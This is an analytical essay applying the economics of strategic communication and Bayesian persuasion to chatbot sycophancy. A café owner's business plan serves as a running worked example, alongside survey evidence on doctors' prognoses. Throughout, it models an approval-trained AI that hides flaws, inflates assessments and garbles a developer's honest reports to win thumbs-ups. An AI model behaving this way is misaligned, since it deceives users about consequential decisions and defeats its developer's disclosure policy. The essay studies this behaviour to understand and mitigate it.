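A chatbot can easily feign ignorance about a café plan, because "it's hard to say without more data" is often true. The October 2025 Model Spec's ban on withholding important information is aimed at this behaviour, but a user would struggle to tell a breach from honest uncertainty. A second opinion may help. Barigozzi and Levaggi report Kőszegi's finding that a second doctor discloses more bad news than the first, because a patient who has heard "no diagnosis" twice becomes more suspicious.

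When there is a treatment to choose, the doctor may also disclose very bad news. Suppose the hopeful treatment is the right choice for results above 0.2, a wrong choice does harm equal to four times the result's distance from 0.2, $w$ is 0.5 and she has the result 90% of the time. She reveals results above about 0.31 and hides those between 0.16 and 0.31. She also reveals results below 0.16, because a patient who heard nothing would choose the hopeful treatment and suffer badly for it. Kőszegi compares her to a wife who says nothing about her husband's minor irresponsibility but becomes blunt when it threatens the marriage. A model that behaved like this would warn the café owner about a fatal flaw but not mention a serious one that wasn't fatal.

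### Rules fixed in advance

The doctor's problem is that she decides case by case. If she could publicly bind herself to recommend the cautious treatment exactly when it is better, the patient would average 0.5 in the worked example for any value of $w$. Kőszegi suggests that professional norms and guidelines partly serve this purpose. Medical norms have changed a good deal. *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* (Cox and Fritz, 2025) discusses doctors' wish to spare patients worry, which fifty years ago commonly meant not telling them they had terminal cancer.

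Norms work poorly when nobody can describe the right action in advance, which is often when people most need an expert. OpenAI's latest Model Spec, which leaves such cases to the model's judgement, has the same problem.

A cruder rule is to do the same thing every time. This can't help a patient who chooses his own treatment, because he would ignore advice that was worse than none. It can help when the adviser acts on the person's behalf. Kőszegi imagines an army deciding whether to defend a city that is hard to hold. Its commanders will fight if they are confident of winning, so the soldiers take a retreat as a sign that things are going badly. To protect morale, the commanders also fight in most other cases, but the soldiers guess the reason and lose heart anyway. The army could do better by committing to surrender the city whatever the commanders know. Some AI models now carry out tasks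 as well as giving advice, and a model that kept a doomed project going to avoid disappointing the owner would make the same mistake as the commanders.

### What doctors tell dying patients

Alexander and Christakis (2008), in *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts*, looked for this kind of slant among doctors who had referred 504 terminally ill patients to hospices in Chicago in 1996. Each doctor gave a best guess of how long the patient would live, and also the forecast they would give if the patient or family insisted on one. The best guesses averaged 107 days and the forecasts for patients averaged 116. The patients lived 62 days on average.

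The rise from 107 to 116 is what Kőszegi's model predicts, although the comparison is rough because the second average covers fewer patients. The larger error was already in the doctors' private guesses. Kindness toward the patient doesn't readily explain that error, though doctors may also be sparing their own feelings. Inexperience probably contributed, since doctors who referred more patients to hospices made less biased private guesses.

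Alexander and Christakis expected closer relationships to produce more bias, but neither the length of the relationship nor the number of recent contacts had a significant effect. In an earlier analysis of data from the same study, Christakis and Lamont (2000) found that accuracy fell as the relationship lengthened. There is therefore only weak evidence that affection in particular causes the optimism.

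Doctors also aren't optimistic in every setting. In *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (2016), median forecasts overestimated median survival in thirteen comparisons and underestimated it in five. In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* (2023), intensive care doctors and nurses underestimated survival. When they gave a patient up to a 60% chance of surviving, the true rate was about 20 percentage points higher.

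The form of the question also seems to matter. The Chicago doctors were less biased when they estimated the chances of survival to several dates than when they predicted a single number of days. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists for worst-case, expected and best-case survival times. The estimates were well calibrated, and about 10% of patients died sooner than the worst case, as good calibration would predict. Someone who wants a candid answer from a chatbot might do better to ask for a range than for a single estimate, though nobody has shown that the medical result applies to chatbots.

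### A model that collects only the feeling

Kőszegi's doctor shares both parts of the patient's utility, the feelings before the outcome and the outcome itself. Users usually give a thumbs-up before the outcome, so a language model trained on those ratings is rewarded for the feelings and not for the outcome. Treating it as an adviser with $w=1$, where $w$ is the weight on those feelings, is an inference. Kőszegi's model permits it because a patient chooses treatments in the same way whatever $w$ is, so one can change the adviser's weight without changing the patient.

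The rating-trained model is then a worse adviser than the kind doctor, because the second term kept her from recommending disastrous treatments. In the worked example, the model tells every café owner to sign the lease unless its training gives the later outcome a weight above 3/7. This threshold would be lower if mistakes were more harmful.

Patients' ratings of their doctors give some idea of what such training would reward. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 1,193 people who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread. Chemotherapy doesn't cure these cancers at that stage, but 69% of the lung patients and 81% of the colorectal patients gave answers inconsistent with knowing this. The odds of such an answer were 1.9 times as high among patients who gave their doctors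 a perfect score for communication as among those who gave the lowest scores. The researchers had no recordings of the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the highly rated doctors had misled their patients or whether hopeful patients gave higher marks.

Experiments with scripted videos come closer to isolating the cause. In *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents*, Forth, Hammerle and colleagues (2024) showed 220 parents of children born very prematurely two videos of a doctor explaining a serious complication. Both gave the same odds, but one described them as a 50% chance of survival and the other as a 50% risk of death, and the doctor's manner matched the framing. Most parents (89%) preferred the optimistic version. Those who saw it first rated the doctor's compassion at 34 on a scale from 5 to 50, while those who saw the pessimistic version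 first rated it at 15.

These parents also remembered the odds of survival more accurately, which complicates the case against ratings. Kőszegi's patient takes comfort only from expecting a better outcome, but these parents responded to how the doctor presented the same facts. A model could therefore earn approval by being warm about the café while still reporting the subscription problem. Training on approval rewards that answer, but it may give an even higher reward to a warm answer that omits the problem.

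The collapse at $w=1$ has one odd exception. An adviser who cares only about feelings is willing to tell the truth if the truth and the alternative are equally pleasing. In the worked example, she could give cautious advice when $s$ lies between 0.29 and 0.50 and hopeful advice otherwise. The patient would then expect 0.396 after either, so she would have no reason to deviate, and he would learn whether $s$ lies in that range.

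*Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2022) shows that such arrangements are fragile. If the adviser has slight private tastes unrelated to the facts, she will nearly always prefer one of the messages and send it whatever the facts are. The same problem would probably arise with a language model that has a mild preference for certain phrases.

Barton then asks whether a little empathy for the listener would restore communication. It often does when there are only two possible states of the world, but with more states it can prevent communication. In one of his examples, a salesperson can persuade customers only by sometimes letting them make a costly mistake. An empathetic salesperson won't do that, so customers can't learn anything from the sales talk.

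The worked example goes wrong in the same way. The two messages please the patient equally only because the adviser gives hopeful advice in the worst cases, those below 0.29. If she cares even slightly about outcomes, she will switch those patients to cautious advice. Cautious advice then becomes worse news than hopeful advice, so she starts to avoid it and ends up recommending the hopeful treatment to everyone. The patient's average falls from 0.396 to 0.375, so a little concern for his health leaves him worse off than none. Her concern begins to help him only when its weight passes 3/7.

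## A developer and a model that cannot bind themselves

Kőszegi's doctor examines the patient and advises him herself, so nobody can distort her advice. A developer's report has to pass through the model, which could distort it. Suppose neither the developer nor the model can commit in advance to what it will report, so the developer decides what to tell the model after seeing the facts, and the model decides what to tell the person after hearing from the developer. Economists can work out how many different reports can reach the person this way.

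### Why a biased speaker can only give ranges

The theory began with *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which describes an informed speaker and a listener who acts on what she hears. In the version that economists use most, the facts are a single number $\theta$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In our example, the listener is the café owner, and $\theta$ is the share of her savings she would invest if she knew everything about her plan. She chooses a share $y$ and wants it to equal $\theta$. The speaker wants her to invest $\theta+b$, where $b$ is the speaker's bias.

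If the receiver believed exact figures, a speaker with $b=1/8$ who knew that $\theta$ was 0.5 would say 0.625. The receiver would learn to discount the figure, which would give the speaker a reason to inflate it further. Crawford and Sobel proved that the speaker can credibly say only which of several ranges $\theta$ lies in.

With $b=1/8$ there are at most two ranges, from 0 to 1/4 and from 1/4 to 1. The café owner responds to each report by investing the middle of its range, either 1/8 or 5/8. If the speaker knows that $\theta$ is exactly 1/4, its preferred investment is 3/8, halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the reports. It prefers the low report for any lower $\theta$ and the high report for any higher $\theta$. The upper range is three times as long because the bias leads the speaker to give middling plans the high report.

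Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the general formulas. Each range is longer than the one below it by $4b$, so $j$ ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if

$$b<\frac{1}{2j(j-1)}$$

Two ranges are possible only if the bias is below 1/4, and three only if it is below 1/12. Even then, the listener may ignore everything the speaker says, but both do best with as many ranges as possible.

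### What gets through a chain

In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) place any number of intermediaries, each with its own bias, between the speaker and the listener. They begin with pure-strategy equilibria, in which nobody randomises. In these equilibria an intermediary never improves communication, making it more biased never helps, and the order of the intermediaries doesn't matter.

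If nobody randomises, each message the developer can send leads to one action by the person. The developer is in effect choosing from a menu of actions, as it would if it spoke to the person directly, so the chain can't achieve anything that direct talk can't. The intermediaries can only shorten the menu, because each of them has to be willing to pass on every message instead of swapping it for another. A more biased intermediary is willing in fewer cases. Its willingness depends only on its own bias and the menu, so its place in the chain doesn't matter.

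To apply this to a flattering model, suppose the developer is honest and wants the café owner to invest exactly $\theta$. The model's payoff gives weight $L$ to pleasing her, which it does by justifying a larger investment, and weight $1-L$ to accuracy:

$$L\,y-(1-L)(y-\theta)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $y$ to zero gives the investment the model would choose for her:

$$y=\theta+\frac{L}{2(1-L)}$$

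The flattering model therefore behaves like Crawford and Sobel's speaker with a bias of $b=L/(2(1-L))$.

Now let the developer tell the model which of $N$ equal ranges $\theta$ lies in, and nothing more. If the middle of that range is $m$, the model would like the person to invest $m+b$. Passing the report on leads her to invest $m$, and exaggerating by one step leads her to invest $m+1/N$. The model has no reason to exaggerate as long as $m+b$ is at least as close to $m$ as to the next step up, which means

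$$\frac1N\ge 2b,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\le\frac{1-L}{L}$$

We assume that the model reports honestly when honest and dishonest reports are equally good. The person's expected squared error is then the variance within a range of length $1/N$, which is $1/(12N^2)$. The table compares this error with the error when a model knows $\theta$ exactly and speaks for itself.

| Weight on pleasing, $L$ | Bias, $b$ | Most reports if the model knows only the range | Expected squared error | Most reports if the model knows $\theta$ exactly | Expected squared error |
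|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 9 | 0.0010 | 3 | 0.0175 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.0052 | 2 | 0.0365 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.0208 | 1 | 0.0833 |
| Above 1/3 | Above 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 1 | 0.0833 |

A single report carries no information, so communication has collapsed in the last row, even though the model still gives accuracy nearly twice the weight of pleasing. This is less bad than it sounds because the weights depend on the units, and squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1 are small. Raising the investment by 0.1 above the truth adds $0.1L$ to the model's payoff and subtracts only $0.01(1-L)$, so equal weights would heavily favour flattery. The threshold of 1/3 is specific to this example and doesn't carry over to real chatbots.

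The ranges must be equal in length because the developer can't commit to a disclosure policy either. When $\theta$ lies near a boundary, an honest developer will send whichever report brings the investment closer to $\theta$. The boundary must therefore be halfway between the two investments, and since each investment is the middle of its range, neighbouring ranges must have the same length. A developer that could commit to a policy in advance could use unequal ranges.

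Making the ranges unequal wouldn't raise the counts in the table. Honest reporting requires neighbouring investments to be at least $2b$ apart, and the lowest and highest investments are always less than 1 apart. At $L=0.2$ the required gap is 1/4, so there isn't room for a fifth investment. Above $L=1/3$ even two ranges won't work, because the required gap is more than 1/2 and the middles of any two ranges that together cover the whole scale are exactly 1/2 apart.

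The result about order matters for products that pass text through several models. If one model has $L=0.1$ and another has $L=0.2$, at most four reports survive, whichever comes first. With two models at $L=0.2$, four also survive, so the loss doesn't accumulate along the chain. Opposite biases don't cancel, because a harsh reviewer with a bias of −1/8 needs the same gap of 1/4 between investments as a flatterer with a bias of +1/8. Putting one after the other still leaves four reports. These conclusions hold only if nobody randomises.

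They also depend on the models forming a single line. The *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) gives an example with two intermediaries whose biases are both 0.8. In a line, either of them would turn every "low" into "high", and the listener would learn nothing. If the speaker instead tells each of them separately and both report to the listener, she can assume the worst and choose 0 whenever their reports disagree. Neither intermediary then gains by exaggerating alone, so both pass on the truth.

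This seems to support asking a second chatbot only if each one exaggerates independently. If developers trained both on similar ratings, the two may well exaggerate together, and the café owner would see no disagreement to punish. Her reaction to disagreement is also somewhat arbitrary, because the reports never disagree in this equilibrium and she has no experience to base it on.

### Why it can help to tell the model less

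At $L=0.2$, a model that has only the range can convey four reports, while a model that has the exact value of $\theta$ can convey only two. The person's expected squared error is 1/192 in the first case and 7/192 in the second.

Suppose the person expects the model to report which of four equal ranges contains $\theta$, and $\theta$ is 0.2. An honest report would name the lowest range, and she would invest 0.125. A model that knows the exact figure would like her to invest 0.325. Reporting the next range up would lead her to invest 0.375, which is much closer, so the model exaggerates. A model that knows only that $\theta$ is in the lowest range expects $\theta$ to be 0.125 on average, and would like her to invest 0.25. Reporting the next range up would overshoot that amount by as much as an honest report would undershoot it, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

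For a chatbot, this would mean that a separate system grades the café plan in one of four bands and gives the chat model only the band. The model could then explain the grade with no incentive to inflate it. But if the café owner pastes the plan into the chat, the model can judge which plans are at the top of a band, and the second column of counts applies instead of the first. The method helps only if the model hasn't seen the plan, which is hard to arrange when people use chatbots because they can read documents. A model that hasn't seen the plan could also give less advice on how to fix it.

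The developer can't get the same benefit by telling the model everything and relying on it to use four bands. The model will use only two, which gives the developer a reason to lie to it. If $\theta$ is 0.3 and the model honestly reports "high" to the person, the investment is 0.625. A report of "low" leads to an investment of 0.125, which is closer to the truth. A developer that wants the person to be accurate would therefore tell the model that $\theta$ was below 1/4.

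Research on human experts supports the general idea that ignorance can help. Jain and Roy cite 2001 work by Fischer and Stocken showing that communication can be best when the expert is imperfectly informed. They also cite several later papers on how to design what the expert gets to know.

A model that knows everything can still be informative if its bias fades at one end of the scale. In *The art of brevity*, Alonso and Rantakari (2022) study speakers who agree with the listener completely about an extreme case. Suppose a model's bias is $\theta/8$, so that it hardly flatters the worst plans at all. The boundary between two ranges is again where the model is indifferent. If $x_i$ are the boundaries in order, this requires

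$$\left(1+\tfrac18\right)x_i=\frac{x_{i-1}+2x_i+x_{i+1}}{4}$$

and doubling the boundary each time satisfies it. The ranges run from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, from 1/8 to 1/4 and so on without end, so the model can describe bad plans in very fine detail and good ones only roughly. The expected squared error is 1/84, or about 0.012. A model with the same average bias of 1/16 for every plan would leave an error of about 0.020.

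Alonso and Rantakari prove that in cases like this one, no go-between or longer conversation could improve on a single direct message. So a developer that can't remove a model's bias might at least try to remove it for the worst plans, where the café owner has the most to lose.

### A model that cares only about pleasing

As $L$ approaches 1, the model's payoff stops depending on accuracy and only increases with the café owner's investment. In that limit, its messages tell her nothing useful. Suppose the model sometimes sends a message that leads her to invest $y_1$ and sometimes one that leads her to invest $y_2$, with $y_1<y_2$. Its payoff is higher with $y_2$ whatever the facts are, so it would never send the first message, which contradicts the assumption. Every message it uses must therefore lead to the same investment, the 1/2 she would have chosen without advice, and her expected squared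 error stays at 1/12.

The proof doesn't mention the developer. The model's own payoff prevents the developer's reports from changing the investment, however carefully the developer writes them and whether they are coarse or exact.

The one exception is that the model could tell her whether $\theta$ is near the middle of the scale or near one of the ends, since her best investment is 1/2 in both cases. This exception is as fragile as the equally pleasing messages in Kőszegi's model. It doesn't exist when there are only two possible facts, such as "sound" and "flawed", because two beliefs that please her equally are then the same belief.

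In 2020, Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid developed a general theory of speakers whose payoff depends on what the listener does and not on the facts. Corrao and Dai (2024), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, explain the main result with a graph. They plot the speaker's payoff against the listener's belief, then fill in every dip to the height of the lower of its two sides. The filled-in curve, called the quasiconcave envelope, shows the most the speaker can get by talking, for each belief the listener might start from.

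The dips matter because a speaker of this kind must get the same payoff from every message it uses. If one message gave a higher payoff, the speaker would send it regardless of the facts. To convey anything, the speaker must be able to induce two different beliefs that give it the same payoff, which is impossible if the curve only rises.

Corrao and Dai's example is a seller whose product is either good or bad. The seller profits when buyers believe that the product is good, but loses some reputation if they expect too much and are disappointed later. In the paper's figures, beliefs of 0% and 55% are equally good for the seller, and any belief in between is worse. If buyers start at 30%, the seller can adopt a policy that admits the product is bad about 45% of the time and raises their belief to 55% the rest of the time. This teaches buyers something even though the seller doesn't care about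 the truth for its own sake.

This suggests a possible use for delayed ratings. If the café owner also rates the chatbot after the café has opened, very high hopes could lower that later rating by more than they raise the immediate one. But whether this helps depends on how the penalty grows with her belief. If her immediate approval and her later disappointment both rise linearly with her belief, the difference between them is also linear, with no dips to fill. The model then favours either the highest possible belief or the lowest, and conveys no information in either case.

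Corrao and Dai also consider a neutral mediator who takes the speaker's report and passes on a randomised version under rules fixed in advance. The speaker will tell the mediator the truth only if its payoff and the listener's belief are uncorrelated across the messages the listener might receive. With two possible facts and a payoff that always rises with the listener's belief, the correlation is positive unless that belief never changes. So placing a neutral mediator after a pure flatterer doesn't help either.

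### How a biased intermediary can help

Randomising can help when the speaker has milder biases. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, look for the best neutral mediator in Crawford and Sobel's setting. A mediator who merely relays messages, or withholds some of them, adds nothing, since the speaker could have done the same without help. The best mediators add noise. For a speaker with bias $b$ up to 1/2, they reduce the listener's expected squared error to

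$$\frac{b(1-b)}{3}$$

and above 1/2 no mediator can help. Noise works because the speaker dislikes risk. As Alonso and Rantakari explain, if the reports that favour the speaker also lead to less predictable actions, the speaker has less reason to make them falsely.

The gains from mediation are often small. With $b=0.1$, the best mediator lowers the error from 0.0308 with direct talk to 0.0300, and Goltsman and colleagues show that for biases below 1/8 a two-stage conversation does equally well. With $b=1/8$, the best mediator's error is 7/192, the same as with direct talk. A neutral mediator therefore couldn't improve on the flattering model with $L=0.2$ that knows everything, but keeping that model ignorant would cut the error to one seventh. The gain is larger at $b=1/4$, where direct talk conveys no information and mediation lowers the error from 0.083 to 0.063.

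There is some evidence that people respond to mediation in this way. According to *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019), a laboratory experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim found that mediation led speakers to reveal more, which raised the listener's payoff.

Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proved that for any bias between speaker and listener, some self-interested mediator does as well as the best neutral one. No one has to bind this mediator to a rule, because its own interests lead it to add the right noise.

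*Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with a lobbyist, a committee and a legislature. The lobbyist wants a budget 0.3 higher than the legislature does, so no information would get through if they spoke directly. The committee wants a budget 2/15 (about 0.13) lower than the legislature does.

In the equilibrium their formulas give, the lobbyist tells the committee "low" when $\theta$ is below 0.13 and "high" otherwise. The committee always relays "low" unchanged, but it changes "high" to "low" about 13% of the time. The legislature knows this, so it sets a budget of 0.30 after "low" and 0.57 after "high". Without the committee's changes, the budget after "low" would be only 0.07. The higher budget makes the lobbyist willing to say "low" when it's true. The committee is willing to randomise because, after hearing "high",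 it would like a budget of 0.43, halfway between 0.30 and 0.57.

The legislature's expected squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.070, the best a neutral mediator could do. The improvement is modest, but it overturns the results about pure strategies. The intermediary makes communication possible where direct talk would fail. A biased committee does better than an unbiased one, which would pass on whatever the lobbyist said.

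The order of the intermediaries now matters too. Suppose a second committee with an upward bias of 0.2 joins the chain. If it sits between the lobbyist and the first committee, $\theta$ averages 0.07 when it hears "low". It would like a budget of 0.27, so it passes on "low". If it comes after the first committee, it also hears "low" when the first committee has changed the message, and $\theta$ averages 0.30. It would then like a budget of 0.50, so it changes "low" to "high" and communication fails. An upward-biased intermediary can do less harm early in the chain, but a flattering chatbot usually comes at the end.

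The supplementary appendix to *Hierarchical cheap talk* shows that a committee doesn't have to randomise with exactly the right probability, a requirement that may seem implausible. If others are slightly unsure how biased the committee is, it can behave predictably given its actual bias and still look random to them. People are unsure how sycophantic a given chatbot is, so this part of the theory carries over quite naturally.

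### Whether a sycophant qualifies

The benefit depends on the speaker having a bias that the intermediary can offset, and an honest developer has none. If it could speak directly to the café owner, it would tell her $\theta$ exactly and she would believe it, so a model in between can at best match that. OpenAI's published rules describe such a developer, though it may not always follow them.

A developer might instead want people to be too optimistic, perhaps because it earns a commission when they invest. *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction* (Mechtenberg and Münster, 2012) reports Ivanov's finding that a mediator with a smaller bias in the same direction as the speaker can't improve on direct talk. It then shows that a mediator with a larger bias sometimes can, if nobody else knows whether the mediator is biased.

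In their example, $\theta$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. A developer with a bias of 0.6 who speaks directly to the person can convey only whether $\theta$ is 0, which leaves an expected squared error of 0.5. If the message instead goes through a model that is unbiased 90% of the time and otherwise has a bias of 1, the developer also reveals when $\theta$ is 1, and the error falls to 0.20. The developer stops exaggerating because the model might exaggerate again and push the person's action much too high. This works only if the model is unbiased at least about 70% of the time and the developer's own bias isn't too large.

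A sycophant fits Ivanov's result best when the developer is too cautious. A company afraid of lawsuits might prefer that people invest less than the facts justify. Reversing the committee example gives a developer with a bias of −0.3 and a model with a bias of 2/15, which corresponds to $L\approx0.21$. The developer calls a plan "excellent" only if $\theta$ is above 0.87 and otherwise calls it "ordinary". The model changes "ordinary" to "excellent" about 13% of the time, so the café owner invests 0.70 after "excellent" and 0.43 after "ordinary". If "excellent" were fully reliable, she would invest 0.93 after hearing it, which is too much for the developer ever to use the word. The model's occasional flattery lowers that investment enough that the developer is willing to say "excellent" when a plan deserves it.

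Even this developer cannot convey any information once $L$ is above 1/3. The investment after any message equals the average of $\theta$ given that message, so a model that speaks last will send the lower of two messages only if the resulting investments are at least $2b$ apart. That holds whether or not anyone randomises, and no set of reports about $\theta$ can produce two or more investments that are all more than 1/2 apart.

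## A developer who fixes its disclosure policy in advance

In the previous section, the developer and the model both chose their words after learning the facts, and a model that optimized only for approval conveyed almost nothing. Suppose the developer instead publishes its disclosure policy before anyone asks about a café, and keeps to it. Suppose also people know how the model treats the reports it receives, perhaps because they have used it many times. A model that optimizes only for approval may then pass on all the bad news or none of it, depending on how approval rises with the person's confidence.

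Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, worked out what information can reach a receiver through mediators. They had human organisations in mind, such as a board whose information reaches the engineers through a chief executive and a team leader.

The developer moves first by choosing a policy, which sets how likely each report is if the plan is sound and if it is flawed. The model sees the policy and chooses its own rule, which sets how likely each message is after each report. The model learns about the plan only from the report, so its rule can garble the report but can't add to it. The developer learns whether the plan is sound only after the policy and the rule are set and the person knows both. The report, the message and the person's decision then follow in that order. The model is therefore also committed to its rule, and can't depart from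 it to change "flawed" to "sound" for a particular plan.

No published model seems to combine a developer that commits to a policy, an AI model that alters its reports and a person who reads the result, so applying this theory to chatbots is an inference. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) comes close, with a company that commits to a reporting policy and a user who knows the policy, but it has no separate AI model that could depart from it. Sycophancy arises there even though nobody rewards agreement, because reports that confirm the user's view receive less scrutiny. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) has three parties but isn't about AI. Its intermediary privately chooses what information to gather, and the principal can influence that choice only through payments.

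### Which reports the model passes on

Let $q$ be the person's belief that the plan is sound, and $v_M(q)$ the approval the model receives when she holds that belief. Suppose the developer's two reports would leave her belief at either 20% or 90%. The model could send the same message in place of some reports of each kind. If it replaced equal numbers of each, that message would leave her belief at 55%. The model gains from this if $v_M(0.55)$ is higher than the average of $v_M(0.2)$ and $v_M(0.9)$.

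The model can choose any mixture, so it has no reason to garble only if none of them would gain it anything:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,v_M(q_k)\;\ge\;v_M\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k q_k\Big)\quad\text{for all weights }\alpha_k$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Arieli and colleagues call beliefs that meet this condition affine dominating. On a graph of approval against belief, the straight line between the points at 20% and 90% must lie on or above the curve all the way along.

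Their theorem for a single intermediary states that the best the developer can achieve is

$$\max\;\sum_k \alpha_k\,v_S(q_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k\alpha_k q_k=p$$

where $v_S$ is the developer's payoff, $p$ is the prior, and the beliefs $q_k$ have to be affine dominating for the model. Here the weights are the probabilities of the reports.

The proof uses the fact that if the model would garble a policy, the developer could adopt the garbled version itself. The model would then pass that version on unchanged, because it could have garbled the original policy further and did not. The developer therefore loses nothing by considering only policies that the model passes on unchanged, which are the policies that meet the condition. The developer also never needs more reports than there are possible facts, so two are enough for a plan that is either sound or flawed.

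A single model can therefore never benefit the developer. A developer who spoke directly to the person could choose any beliefs that average to the prior, and the model only removes some of those options. This holds even for a developer that wants to mislead people. The helpful committee in the previous section made up for the lobbyist's inability to commit, but this developer can commit.

### How the shape of approval decides the outcome

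The café owner again starts at 60%, and her approval could follow any of three curves. The table gives the average approval the model receives when it reports every flaw, hides half of them or hides them all.

| Approval at belief $q$ | Reports all flaws | Hides half | Hides all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt q$ | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| $q$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $q^2$ | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The curve $\sqrt q$ is strictly concave, so each extra point of confidence adds less approval than the one before. A line segment joining two points on the curve lies below it, so the model gains by merging any two reports that would leave the person with different beliefs. It therefore merges them all, and the person learns nothing from its reports, whatever policy the developer publishes. Caplin and Leahy's patient, who is upset by certainty of either kind, also has a concave curve.

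The function $q^2$ is convex, so the lines lie above the curve. Reporting every flaw then earns the most approval, because the delight at a reliable verdict of "sound" outweighs the disappointment at a verdict of "flawed".

When approval is a straight-line function of belief, average approval depends only on the person's average belief, which flattery can't raise. The model therefore gains nothing by garbling the information. Arieli and colleagues assume that an intermediary with nothing to gain from garbling passes on what it receives. Under the same assumption, all the information reaches the person here.

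Only a strictly concave curve causes a collapse from every starting belief. If some stretch of the curve is straight, or sags below the line between its ends, the developer can get some information to anyone whose starting belief lies inside that stretch. We can't tell from the preference studies described earlier which shape fits chatbot users, because those studies compare answers without recording how confident each answer made the person.

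A model may also give some weight to accuracy. Let $L$ be its weight on pleasing, as before, and let approval follow the formula for Caplin and Leahy's patient. A person with belief $q$ has an expected squared error of $q(1-q)$, so the model's payoff is

$$L\left[aq-b\left(q-\tfrac12\right)^2\right]-(1-L)\,q(1-q)$$

The second derivative of the payoff, $2(1-L)-2bL$, is the same at every belief, so the payoff is convex everywhere if $L$ is below $1/(1+b)$ and strictly concave everywhere if $L$ is above it. When $b=1$, the model reports everything if pleasing has less than half the weight, and nothing if it has more. A small change in training could therefore switch the model from reporting everything to reporting nothing.

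When $b=0$, approval is linear, and the model reports everything as long as accuracy has any weight. In the previous section, a model with the same kind of payoff conveyed nothing once $L$ passed 1/3, because people couldn't see its rule. If they could, exaggerating would only reduce the model's accuracy, without raising the average investment.

### People who approve above a threshold

A thumbs-up button records only a yes or a no. Suppose the person clicks it whenever a message leaves her at least 50% confident in the plan. Approval then jumps from 0 to 1 at 50% confidence, and the outcome depends on how confident she was before the message.

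If she starts at 30% and hears the whole truth, she approves 30% of the time. The model can do better by also praising a share $x$ of the flawed plans, as long as praise still leaves her at 50% or more:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7x}\ge\frac12,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x\le\frac37$$

It therefore praises 3/7 of the flawed plans and earns approval 60% of the time. The same arithmetic gives the conviction rate of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, but he designs the investigation himself, whereas this developer asked for complete honesty.

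No other policy would win more approvals. Suppose one report left her below 50% and another left her above it. On the graph, the line between those two points would pass below the curve at 50%, where approval already reaches its maximum. The model would therefore dilute the better report until it left her at exactly 50%.

If the user starts out 70% confident that a plan is sound, she approves it without hearing anything. Any report that took her below 50% would lose the model a thumbs-up, so the model merges it with better news. The most informative policy that the model won't alter moves her confidence to either 50% or 100%. That policy labels 4/7 of the sound plans "excellent" and every other plan "ordinary". She is certain that a plan is sound after "excellent" and 50% confident after "ordinary". She approves in both cases, so the model passes on both reports.

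The developer can get this much information through only by adopting the vaguer policy itself. If the developer demands full disclosure, the model can get a thumbs-up every time by giving all plans the same message, and preserving the split would not raise its payoff.

| Prior and policy | Beliefs after the message | Approval | Expected squared error | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, full disclosure, garbled by the model | 0% or 50% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.28 bits |
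| 70%, full disclosure, merged into one message | 70% | 100% | 0.21 | 0 bits |
| 70%, "excellent" or "ordinary" | 50% or 100% | 100% | 0.15 | 0.28 bits |

With either prior, the error would be 0.21 without a message, and full disclosure would provide 0.88 bits of information. Only the person who starts at 30% ever hears definite bad news, because the model discloses 4/7 of the flaws in that case. The person who starts at 70% is more likely to sign a lease because she is already optimistic.

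Whether the split helps her depends on how confident she must be to sign. If she will sign at 50%, she signs after either report. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) counts this as no information, because the report never changes what she does. It proves that when a person already leans toward an action, a single intermediary who always wants that action is enough to produce this outcome, wherever it sits in the chain. If the lease requires 75% confidence, however, the split helps her, because she now signs for the excellent plans and would otherwise have signed nothing.

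The theorem as stated requires a continuous approval curve, and a curve with a threshold is not continuous. Arieli and colleagues extend the theorem to this case in an appendix by allowing approximate equilibria, in which the model garbles a report only if doing so gains it more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The figures above are the limits as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

### When people can't see how the model reports

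If the person can't observe the model's rule, the model can switch messages without changing what she takes each one to mean. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, treat this as the case of a speaker with no credibility. As in the previous section, a model whose only objective is approval can then use different messages only if they all earn the same amount of approval.

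If approval always rises with confidence, the model's reports then carry no information, whatever the shape of the curve. Even the model with the $q^2$ curve, which reported every flaw when people could see its rule, would now call flawed plans sound, because praising any particular plan gets more approval than criticizing it.

For the person who starts at 30%, only praise earns a thumbs-up, so the model would praise every flawed plan instead of 3/7 of them, and she would learn to ignore the praise. Reports could still differ if none of them ever raised her belief to 50%, but the model would have no reason to send the right one. For the person who starts at 70%, however, the model can still distinguish "excellent" plans from "ordinary" ones, because both words earn approval.

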